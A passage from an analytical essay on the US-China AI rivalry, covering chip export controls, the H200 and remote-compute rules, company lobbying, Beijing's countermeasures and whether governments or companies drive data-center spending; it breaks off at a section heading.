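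The Chinese government has the power to direct companies, but it may seldom use that power to set their budgets. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before it was due, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan. In AI, officials have intervened most visibly in the choice of chips. They required companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips, and pressed some leading labs to adapt models to Chinese chips before releasing them. Feng reports that ByteDance gave Chinese chips a larger share of its 2026 budget partly in response to Beijing's call and partly to protect itself from political risk.

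There is much less evidence that officials decide how much these companies spend. Alibaba has shareholders in New York and Hong Kong who can sell when they dislike its plans, and ByteDance has lenders to repay. Subsidies don't necessarily make companies more obedient. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, finds that China often subsidizes whole industries instead of chosen companies, and that 80% of the support comes from local governments. That draws in more competitors and cuts profits. Under this system, profits in the electric vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024.

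State ownership is growing, however. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined the October round. China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the money, and China Telecom also took part. The round's investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek, so China Mobile owns only about 1.3% of the company, far too little to outvote Liang. But the two carriers are building much of the national computing network, and DeepSeek may come to need them more for compute than for investment.

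## How chip export controls link the two rivalries

The US government has more influence over how much compute Chinese companies can get than over how much American companies buy. Since October 2022 it has decided which American-designed chips Tencent and Alibaba may buy, and in November 2026 it began to restrict what they can rent abroad. American companies have lobbied both for and against the controls because they affect their sales and their competitors.

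### The rules from 2022 to 2024

Under an export control, a company needs a license to send listed goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who gets one. BIS also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so its rules can cover Nvidia chips that go straight from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to a foreign customer.

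On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* calls the rules a landmark in US-China relations. The rules also restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines, since a ban on foreign chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equally good ones. In the earlier formula for capacity, the chip ban reduces *c*, the performance of each chip a Chinese builder can get. The machine limits hold down *N*, the number of chips, because Chinese factories make fewer good ones.

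Officials defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanges data with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* considers this a mistake, because a manufacturer could understate that speed or let the buyer change it after the sale. Officials also underestimated how far a developer could get with many weaker chips, an approach that is wasteful but works. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The controls were meant to hold Chinese factories to less advanced 14- or 16-nanometer processes.

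BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. Rhodium Group's *All In* described this as a big bet that time and innovation were on the American side, even as China tried to replace American technology. Chinese companies were already finding other ways to get chips. The speech recognition company iFlyTek had rented Nvidia's A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, and critics accused the face recognition company SenseTime of buying banned parts through intermediaries.

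In December 2024 BIS added 140 companies and organizations in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to its list of restricted buyers, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. It also restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, now Huawei's most severe shortage.

Some of Huawei's own AI chips came from Taiwan. In October 2024 a research firm took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had apparently made it for another customer. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling contract chipmakers to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

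### Two reversals under Trump

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within US export limits. The Trump administration halted sales of it in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that July the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting, and regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20.

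In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. The decision followed a meeting with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20 at the calculations used in training. BIS began reviewing applications one by one in January, and Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

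In July, the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Chinese officials began licensing imports case by case in August, but required companies to keep most of their chips outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each buyer's American license reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, and several large internet companies received about 10,000 each.

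Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the stored chips would equal about two-thirds of the compute Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year. But the 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, which would cover 600,000 chips only if each sold for $4,000, a fraction of the normal price. Some of the chips may not yet count as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

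On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The halt changes little for Chinese builders if Beijing was going to refuse most of the chips anyway.

### Smuggled chips and rented compute

Smugglers get around the controls by shipping the hardware to China. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China, a case that Anthropic cites in its May 2026 policy paper. American and Singaporean authorities have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump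 administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Renting chips was simpler, and until November it was usually legal. The controls applied to the sale of a chip, so a Chinese company could train a model on banned chips in Malaysia as long as someone else owned them. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models this way in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" around the limits on physical exports. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) claims that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, but it does not explain what those signs are, so the claim is best treated as a suspicion.

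In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had not acted on it when the administration, through BIS, filed its own rule on November 16, which took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The parent company's location counts, so ByteDance cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

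BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold works out at

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 16} = 750 \text{ H100s}$$

This is less than 1% of the compute at Huawei's Horinger campus. It is enough to serve customers or run experiments, but DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips to train its V3 model in 2024, and leading models now need far more. A customer also can't spread a large job over several small sites, because the rule counts linked data centers together. Data centers that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

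The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement. Microsoft may therefore be able to equip a data center in Malaysia without the license that a Malaysian competitor needs. This gives American cloud companies an advantage even over firms that are not Chinese.

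The investment bank Jefferies thinks the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, Technopolis News reports. At Bernstein's prices, Nvidia's GPUs for a one-gigawatt site cost nearly $14 billion, so that much revenue would buy enough GPUs for roughly 3 to 4.5 GW. All the chips Huawei makes this year would fill a little over 2 GW, and they are weaker than Nvidia's. Jefferies may have counted networking equipment and data centers with few Chinese customers, so the loss to Chinese companies is probably smaller. Even so, Chinese companies may have been about to get more compute from Nvidia chips abroad than from Huawei chips at home.

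Enforcement will be difficult. A license is required only if the seller knows about the Chinese customer, and a data center in Thailand may rent to a company that hides its Chinese owner. American agencies have also disagreed about how strict to be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Lutnick's department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it made the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

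### Anthropic and Nvidia on how to win

Anthropic argued in May that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI models by 2028 if it stopped smuggling, closed access to chips abroad, further restricted chipmaking equipment and prevented Chinese labs from copying American models. Anthropic said this lead would make it easier to set international rules for AI and negotiate with China on safety. It dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead expects an ongoing contest in which a long lead brings lasting advantages.

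The earlier formula for what a lead is worth, turned around, gives a rough check. If one country can use *R* times as much compute as the other, its lead in months is

$$L = 12 \cdot \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

Anthropic cites a study estimating that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China if controls are tightened. If training compute grows by a factor of *G* = 4.2 each year, that is a lead of 20 months, well within Anthropic's range. The formula unrealistically assumes that both countries devote the same share of compute to their largest models and that neither learns from the other. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of compute shares, 70% for the US and 15% for China, would imply a lead of 13 months, but the measured lead is about seven. Rented compute abroad, copying and better algorithms probably account for most of the difference. Anthropic's plan would reduce renting and copying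 but only slow the gains from better algorithms, because Chinese labs would keep finding ways to use their chips more efficiently.

Nvidia argues that if Chinese developers write their software for its chips, they will keep buying American hardware and Huawei will find it harder to build a rival system. If they can't buy Nvidia's chips, the company expects them to help Huawei improve its software, and Huawei to eventually sell the result around the world. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Nvidia measures winning by whose chips people use, rather than by who has the best models, as Anthropic does.

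The shortage of Chinese-made chips weakens Nvidia's case for now. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so an H200 sold to Alibaba would add to China's compute without taking a sale from Huawei. For the same reason, Huawei is unlikely to take over foreign markets soon. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge" and doubted that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency.

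Dependence also requires a reliable supplier and a willing buyer. The American government halted sales of the H20 and then allowed them again within three months. A Chinese company that rewrote its software for Huawei chips during the halt would have had little reason to switch back. And Beijing can refuse to let companies become dependent, as it did with most of the H200s. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Chinese officials would rather build demand for domestic chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

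Nvidia has a stronger case when it says that controls help its Chinese competitors. Chinese designers have gained most of their home market share since the controls began, and buyers who could still get Nvidia's best chips would have had much less reason to switch. Anthropic sees little evidence that the controls have helped, and correctly points out that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before 2022. More customers have not solved the shortage of advanced chipmaking machines and memory, though. A ban on chips alone would probably help Huawei in the long run. The United States avoids much of that effect only while it can also keep the machines and memory away from Chinese factories, which requires cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of the machines.

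Anthropic also argues that a longer US lead over China would make AI safer, because a company with a Chinese rival close behind would rush its releases and skip tests. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete more closely with one another than with any Chinese lab. A two-year lead over China would give Anthropic little extra time for testing if OpenAI were two months behind. The lead would mainly help by making it harder to reject safety rules for all American labs on the grounds that China would catch up.

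Each company would profit from the policy it recommends. Anthropic would face weaker competition from cheap Chinese models, and fewer companies would bid for the chips it needs. Nvidia would have more customers. It can manage without Chinese customers for now, since Kress says orders for newer chips are large enough that the November rules won't hurt total revenue. Chips that Chinese companies can't buy or rent will mostly go to other builders, including American hyperscalers. The controls would hurt Nvidia more if demand elsewhere weakened. For now, its board seems to have accepted them. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, acknowledged that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

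### How Beijing has responded

Chinese officials have tried to replace American chips and to control what leaves their own country. They have restricted H200 imports and have reportedly planned to reserve at least 80% of the technology in a national data center program for Chinese suppliers. These measures reduce computing capacity in the short run. A Chinese lab that waits a year for Huawei chips instead of using Nvidia's loses a year of training, but the Chinese government seems willing to accept that to get a chip supply that the US government cannot cut off.

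Beijing has also retaliated outside AI. In August it responded to US restrictions on Chinese companies by tightening export controls on drones and their components, ordering a security review of imported printers and copiers, and putting six American entities on a sanctions list (China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026)). After the November rule on rented compute, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and threatened further countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

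On October 16 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, in a draft that also covers solar power and biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense, core government work or key information infrastructure. It also covers design methods for AI chips that stack components or pack them closely together (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). Stacking is one way to get more performance out of an older manufacturing process, so Chinese designers are particularly interested in it.

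China's draft rules would restrict only some AI exports. A foreign company could still use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, but a Chinese developer might need a license to install a restricted model on computers abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that already published technology would be exempt, and that open-source exports and Chinese companies' own data centers abroad would get simplified licensing. Public consultation closed on November 15. Until the final rules appear, exporters have to register certain transfers, which already gives officials more information about what is leaving the country.

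China's commerce ministry describes its draft export controls as routine and aimed at no country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. It also cites the danger of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. A list of controlled technologies is also useful in a trade negotiation, though both explanations may be sincere. In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Such limits would hurt these companies, which want customers abroad, and officials seem to have taken this into account by including exemptions in the draft.

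### Mythos and the fear of attack

Company releases can alarm governments as much as official policy does. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Mozilla used it to fix more security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

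By August, officials in Beijing saw Mythos and similar models as possible offensive weapons, and questioned why Anthropic refused to let China use them for ordinary purposes. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026) attributes this to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using the models against China. The first risk Chen listed was domestic, that people would use AI to spread rumors and threaten the political system.

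Anthropic has raised the reverse concern, writing that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Chinese releases have also alarmed American officials. After Moonshot AI released a model in July that reportedly rivaled some of the best American ones, Bessent threatened sanctions if developers were found to have stolen intellectual property. China's commerce ministry promised to respond with "all necessary measures".

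Competition between companies intensifies the rivalry between states. Anthropic had commercial and safety reasons to build a better model and limit who could use it, even without any plan to attack China. But Chinese officials still had to consider what American intelligence agencies might do with it. Reuters reports that concern about such models has prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions, and training those takes compute.

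Some people inside the labs say the pressure comes from other companies. Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote in September that if he stopped working, rivals would develop their models anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also said he particularly didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the post spread widely in China. Liu distrusted American companies, one of which had publicly called for limits on his employer's access to chips, though one engineer's post is weak evidence about Chinese policy.

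### Does the security dilemma fit?

Robert Jervis, the political scientist who developed the theory of the security dilemma in 1978, argued that the dilemma is most dangerous when defensive and offensive weapons look alike and attack has the advantage. Mythos closely fits the first condition, because a hospital can use the model to find and repair a flaw, and an intelligence agency can use it to find and exploit the same flaw. Officials in Beijing can't tell which use Washington intends. It is less clear that attackers have the advantage, because a company that owns the software can look for flaws first.

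American officials may see a ban on chip exports to China as a precaution against Chinese military AI, while Chinese officials may see it as an attempt to hold back their economy. When Beijing then restricts American chips to end its dependence on them, people in Washington who already believe in a race can take that as confirmation. That reaction is hard to document, because American officials have mostly justified new export rules by pointing to gaps in the old ones.

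| Step | What most likely led to it |
|---|---|
| US, October 2023: lower limits on chips | Chips designed to pass the 2022 limits |
| US, January 2026: licenses for the H200 | Talks with Xi and lobbying by Nvidia |
| China, 2026: limits on H200 imports | Fear of dependence on American supply |
| China, August 2026: drone controls and sanctions | US restrictions on Chinese companies |
| China, October 2026: draft AI export controls | Concern about misuse and loss of technology |
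| US, November 2026: limits on rented compute | Chinese use of American chips abroad |

These steps don't fit a classic arms spiral, in which one state builds more because the other has. None was mainly a response to growth in the other country's compute, and several reduced how much compute someone could build. The H200 decisions fit especially badly. If both governments had been convinced that compute would decide a race, the US would not have offered China some of its better chips, and China would have taken all of them. Chinese officials seem to fear being cut off more than being a few months behind.

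The theory also assumes that both states mainly want security. Anthropic disagrees about China, whose leadership it describes as highly motivated to lead in AI and to use it for repression and military advantage. If Anthropic is right, the two countries' aims really conflict, and better communication would help less. China's military ambitions support that view, but its refusal of the H200s and focus on ordinary uses of AI are evidence against it.

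The two governments have kept talking while tightening their rules. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These agreements could make a misunderstanding less dangerous, but they don't limit chips or data centers. The November meeting took place in Shenzhen on the day the rule on rented compute came into force. Trump and Xi left their dispute over AI chips unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

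## Three tests of whether governments or companies drive the building

Washington and Beijing decide which chips Chinese companies can get, but that does not explain why companies in either country want so many. Governments may be driving the building because each fears the other country will get ahead, or companies may be driving it because each fears losing ground to its rivals. These two explanations predict different things about who pays, when spending plans change and what executives tell different audiences.

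If governments were driving the building as Washington drove the Moon landings, public budgets would cover much of the cost, companies would expand their plans after government announcements and foreign breakthroughs, and executives would give shareholders the same national reasons they give senators. If companies were driving it, they would spend mostly their own money, change their plans in response to customers, suppliers or rivals, and talk to shareholders about markets. An ordinary boom in demand would look much like competition between companies on all three tests, so they are better at distinguishing governments from companies than rivalry from demand.

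### Who pays

The draft Chinese plan that Bloomberg described in June would spend 2 trillion yuan, or $295 billion, over five years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 alone, a total that appears both in Fitzgerald and in EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Taking the middle of that range, the yearly Chinese amount as a share of the American one is

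$$\frac{295/5}{730} = \frac{59}{730} \approx 8\%$$

The Chinese program would need about twelve years to spend what the four American companies plan to spend in one.

Chinese companies are also outspending the draft plan. If Tencent spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, and Alibaba keeps to the average of its last two reported quarters, the two will spend roughly $72 billion in a year. ByteDance's budget adds $30 billion, or $70 billion if it adopts the figure it was considering in September. The three companies would then spend $100 billion to $140 billion in total, around twice the state's $59 billion. That is also about what the NDRC expects everyone to invest in computing networks in an average year up to 2030, so the agency is probably either counting fewer kinds of spending or forecasting too little.

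| Who pays | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $720–740 billion | 2026 |
| US government, AI contracts and Intel stake | at most $9.7 billion | one-off, agreed in 2025 |
| Chinese state and its carriers, draft plan | $59 billion | yearly average over five years |
| Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance | about $100–140 billion | one year at the 2026 pace |

Direct American public money is small compared with company spending. The most the Pentagon could pay under its four AI contracts of July 2025, plus the price of the government's Intel stake, is $9.7 billion, or 1.3% of what the four companies plan to spend this year.

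Tax relief is a much bigger federal contribution, though it never appears as spending. The 2025 tax law saves a profitable company an extra $16.80 of tax in the first year on every $100 of equipment. Suppose that half of the four companies' 2026 spending qualifies, which is only a guess, since buildings and equipment abroad mostly do not. Their first-year tax would then fall, in billions of dollars, by

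$$0.5 \times 730 \times 0.168 \approx 61$$

That is about as much as the Chinese draft would spend in a year. But most of it is postponed tax, and the lasting gain is about $9.5 billion. The relief also grows automatically when companies buy more, so here the amount of public money depends on their decisions.

OpenAI has asked the government for more. In comments on the planned AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025) proposed that it guarantee AI projects and promise to buy computing power from them, partly to "signal to markets that the demand will be there". Washington could also end up paying more if companies build too much. In *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors*, Angelo (2026) reports that Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said federal, state and local governments would be among the buyers of any surplus.

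Companies clearly outspend the government in the United States and probably do in China. The Chinese comparison is less certain because the 2 trillion yuan figure comes from an unconfirmed draft. The state-owned carriers that would do much of that spending are also companies. China Mobile has outside shareholders and competes with Alibaba in cloud services, so it might have built some of the same data centers without government instructions.

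Paying for something is also different from causing it. A faster permit costs the government almost nothing but can be worth more than a billion dollars to the owner of a large site. Beijing does not pay for ByteDance's chips, but it has influenced which ones the company buys. Measuring what a government causes requires knowing how much companies would have built without it, which payment data do not show.

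### The DeepSeek shock

Changes in companies' spending plans can help show what drives the building. If fear of China were driving American companies, they should have changed their plans in January 2025, when a Chinese lab startled the industry.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20. The company had already said that the final training run for V3, the model underneath R1, cost less than $6 million. That figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and buying the chips, but investors began to wonder whether American companies needed so much hardware. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

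Economists use event studies to separate the effect of a piece of news from the market's general movement. In a simple version, they subtract from a share's return *r* the return one would expect given the market's return *r*<sub>m</sub>:

$$\text{abnormal return} = r - \beta\, r_m$$

Here *β* measures how strongly Nvidia's share price usually moves with the market. The Nasdaq Composite fell about 3% that day. Even if Nvidia's shares usually moved twice as much as the index, the market's fall would leave about 11 percentage points of Nvidia's fall unexplained. The market also fell largely because of DeepSeek, so this figure probably understates DeepSeek's effect on Nvidia.

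Investors evidently expected the Chinese advance to reduce American orders for chips. If they had expected an arms race, with Washington and the companies buying more chips to stay ahead, Nvidia's shares should have risen, because it is the main supplier.

They were wrong about the orders. On January 29, Meta told investors it was keeping the 2025 budget of $60 billion to $65 billion it had announced five days earlier. Microsoft kept its plan to spend $80 billion on AI data centers in the fiscal year ending that June. On February 4, Alphabet announced $75 billion for 2025, up from $52.5 billion the year before. Two days later, Amazon said it would spend about $100 billion, up from about $83 billion. Together these plans came to more than $315 billion. The four companies had spent about $250 billion in 2024, according to Fitzgerald's figures.

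The timing gives little support to the idea that these spending plans were a response to China. Microsoft published its figure on January 3, before R1 was released, and companies of this size prepare their budgets over months. Alphabet and Amazon could have cut their plans at the last minute, but their choice not to shows only that R1 did not deter them.

Andy Jassy and Sundar Pichai gave a commercial reason for carrying on. They expected cheaper AI to find more uses, so that total spending on it would rise. Lehane wrote in March that the price per token had dropped about 150-fold between OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, so customers had to use more than 150 times as many tokens before their total spending rose. The later shortage of compute suggests that the executives were right about demand, though they also had a strong reason to reassure shareholders who had just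 lost money.

Meta's announcement shows that the order of events proves little. It came four days after R1, a Chinese advance, and three days after Stargate, a rival's building plan announced at the White House. The timing is therefore consistent with crediting Beijing, Washington or OpenAI for Meta's budget. Dates also coincided on July 23, 2025, when the White House published the AI Action Plan and Alphabet raised its spending forecast from $75 billion to $85 billion. Alphabet had scheduled its results in advance and attributed the increase to demand for its cloud services.

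### The 2026 spending plans

In 2026 the four companies raised their forecasts substantially between January and July, then hardly changed them in October.

| Forecast for 2026, in billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given in January–February | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | over 140 (estimate) | over 630 |
| Given in July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
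| Given in October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The figures are from Fitzgerald, except for the first total, which is the sum of the low ends of the ranges and matches Angelo's total. The four companies had added about $87 billion to their plans by July, based on the midpoint of each range. Microsoft accounts for $35 billion of that, but its January figure is only an estimate, so part of the increase may not reflect a change of plan.

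Alphabet (2026) gave the clearest explanation. On July 22 its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, raised the company's forecast to $195–205 billion from $180–190 billion, which was itself an increase on an earlier forecast. The main reason, she said, was that the capacity Alphabet needed to meet growing demand was being delivered faster. Microsoft lowered its forecast in October because outside suppliers were late. Both forecasts changed because of delivery times, not because either company had changed how many data centers it wanted.

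The other two companies' changes also fit a commercial explanation. Amazon had raised its forecast by $20 billion by July, when Jassy said the company could not meet demand. Meta raised the bottom of its range again in October, while telling investors how much compute its Muse model needs.

The companies' forecasts did not track Chinese events especially well. The July increases followed Bloomberg's report on the draft Chinese plan and came in the same month as an impressive model from Moonshot AI. But the four companies' combined forecast fell slightly between July and October, when China published its 9,800-exaflop target and proposed controls on its own AI exports. Alphabet's spending moved much more closely with Google Cloud's signed orders, which grew from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $514 billion in June. Ashkenazi expected just over half of that to become revenue within two years,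 which is more than two years of revenue at the division's second-quarter pace.

Alphabet's July call shows pressure from rivals more clearly than pressure from China. Ross Sandler of Barclays asked what Google was doing to release models faster, beyond renting compute from SpaceX, which has competing models. Pichai defended such deals as a way to keep very large cloud customers. He said a six-month rental might be very expensive, but the customer's contract would pay off over several years. Alphabet was willing to pay a competitor a high price because turning the customer away would have cost it more.

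The timing test is weak even with better dates, because companies usually revise their forecasts only when they report results, every three months. Suppose that notable Chinese advances, American policy announcements and rival product launches each happen once a month on average, at random. The chance that any one kind of event occurs at least once in a given quarter is

$$1 - e^{-3} \approx 0.95$$

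The chance that all three occur is about 86%. Almost every revision will therefore come shortly after something that could plausibly explain it.

Capital spending also lags behind decisions, so new commitments, such as those in Alphabet's $1.08 trillion total, are a better sign of what executives currently want. Meeting even the current spending forecasts depends on suppliers. To reach its forecast range for 2026, Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 23% more than in the third. If it falls short, late deliveries will be a more likely reason than a decision to spend less.

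### What companies tell lawmakers and investors

R1 had a more visible effect on lobbying than on budgets. OpenAI sent the White House its comments on the Action Plan on March 13, 2025, less than seven weeks after Nvidia's fall. In fifteen pages, Lehane used the words "China", "Chinese", "PRC" (People's Republic of China) and "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) 36 times, though this total counts a phrase such as "CCP-controlled China" twice. Transformer had also counted more than 30 mentions. Lehane mentioned DeepSeek eight times and named no American competitor.

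Lehane linked each of OpenAI's five sets of proposals to competition with China. He wanted Congress to override state laws on advanced models, partly because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He wanted the government to protect the right to train models on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies did not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also asked for loans, tax credits and fast permits for data centers, export rules that would help American companies sell to more countries, and faster government purchases of AI.

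His account of DeepSeek served the same purpose. He wrote that R1 was at best on par with several American models, but treated it as proof that the American lead was small and shrinking. He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". Chinese law gives the state power over the company, but there is little sign that officials were directing its research at the time.

OpenAI does not hold public earnings calls, but it describes its position differently when it discusses money. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has presented compute as a competitive advantage, and Sam Altman has said that OpenAI is focused on expanding its own business. Such an advantage matters most against Google and Anthropic, which the March comments do not mention.

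Alphabet's call of July 22, 2026 shows what a hyperscaler discusses with investors. In the prepared remarks and the exchanges with the first six analysts, nobody mentioned China or any Chinese company. Government came up as a customer for security software. Nobody mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft or Meta either, which makes the silence about China less revealing, since executives may simply avoid advertising their competitors.

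Competition was still a large part of the conversation. Two analysts spoke of a "model war", and Pichai used the word "frontier" about twenty times, mostly for the most capable models. When Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how Google divides its own AI chips between customers and internal use, Pichai said the first priority was "what we need to compete at the frontier in terms of AGI development", followed by Search, YouTube and cloud customers. He later said that the amount depends on where the frontier moves.

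Pichai's statement is better evidence than any count of names because he was describing a rule for dividing scarce chips. Google reserves more compute for its models when other labs improve theirs. Those labs could include Chinese ones, but American companies had the leading models, so Google was mostly responding to other American companies. However, the rule covers how Google divides its compute and only indirectly affects how much it buys.

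Counting words can mislead in other ways. Fitzgerald counts how often companies mention superintelligence and recorded zero for both Amazon and Google in October, even though Pichai had told investors three months earlier that AGI had first priority for Google's chips. The July count also covers only one company on one day. A stronger test would compare the same companies' earnings calls over several years with what they sent to Congress and federal agencies in the same months.

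Even that would be hard to interpret, because a company interested only in profit and one that sincerely feared China would say the same things. Both would talk about China at the White House, where the argument works, and about customers to shareholders, who want to know when they will get their money back. Angelo quotes Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson describing the shareholders' complaint as "you're investing all our money". An executive who answered that the spending was for the good of the country would probably make shareholders more unhappy.

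Statements that don't suit their audience are therefore more informative. Mark Zuckerberg made one on Meta's earnings call on January 29, 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell. He brought up DeepSeek and said that one open-source standard would spread around the world, and that for America's national advantage it should be American. He may well have meant it, but Meta was also the American company best known for open models, so the standard he had in mind was presumably its own.

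## Who could slow the building

If American companies build mainly because their American rivals do, Congress could relieve the pressure on its own. A law that bound them all equally would leave their competitive positions about the same, and courts could punish violators. If the two states' fear of each other drives the building, an American law would do much less, because China could carry on. Both governments would have to agree to slow down, and each would need a way to check that the other had. If companies are simply meeting demand, rivalry isn't forcing any of them to build, and the case for slowing them would have to rest on harm to other people.

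Most of the people who called for a slowdown in 2026 wanted developers to delay more powerful models, not to build fewer data centers. A lab that stopped training could still use its chips to serve customers. If inference comes to account for most of the demand for compute, as CAICT expects in China, a pause in training would have less and less effect on the demand for new data centers.

### One company alone

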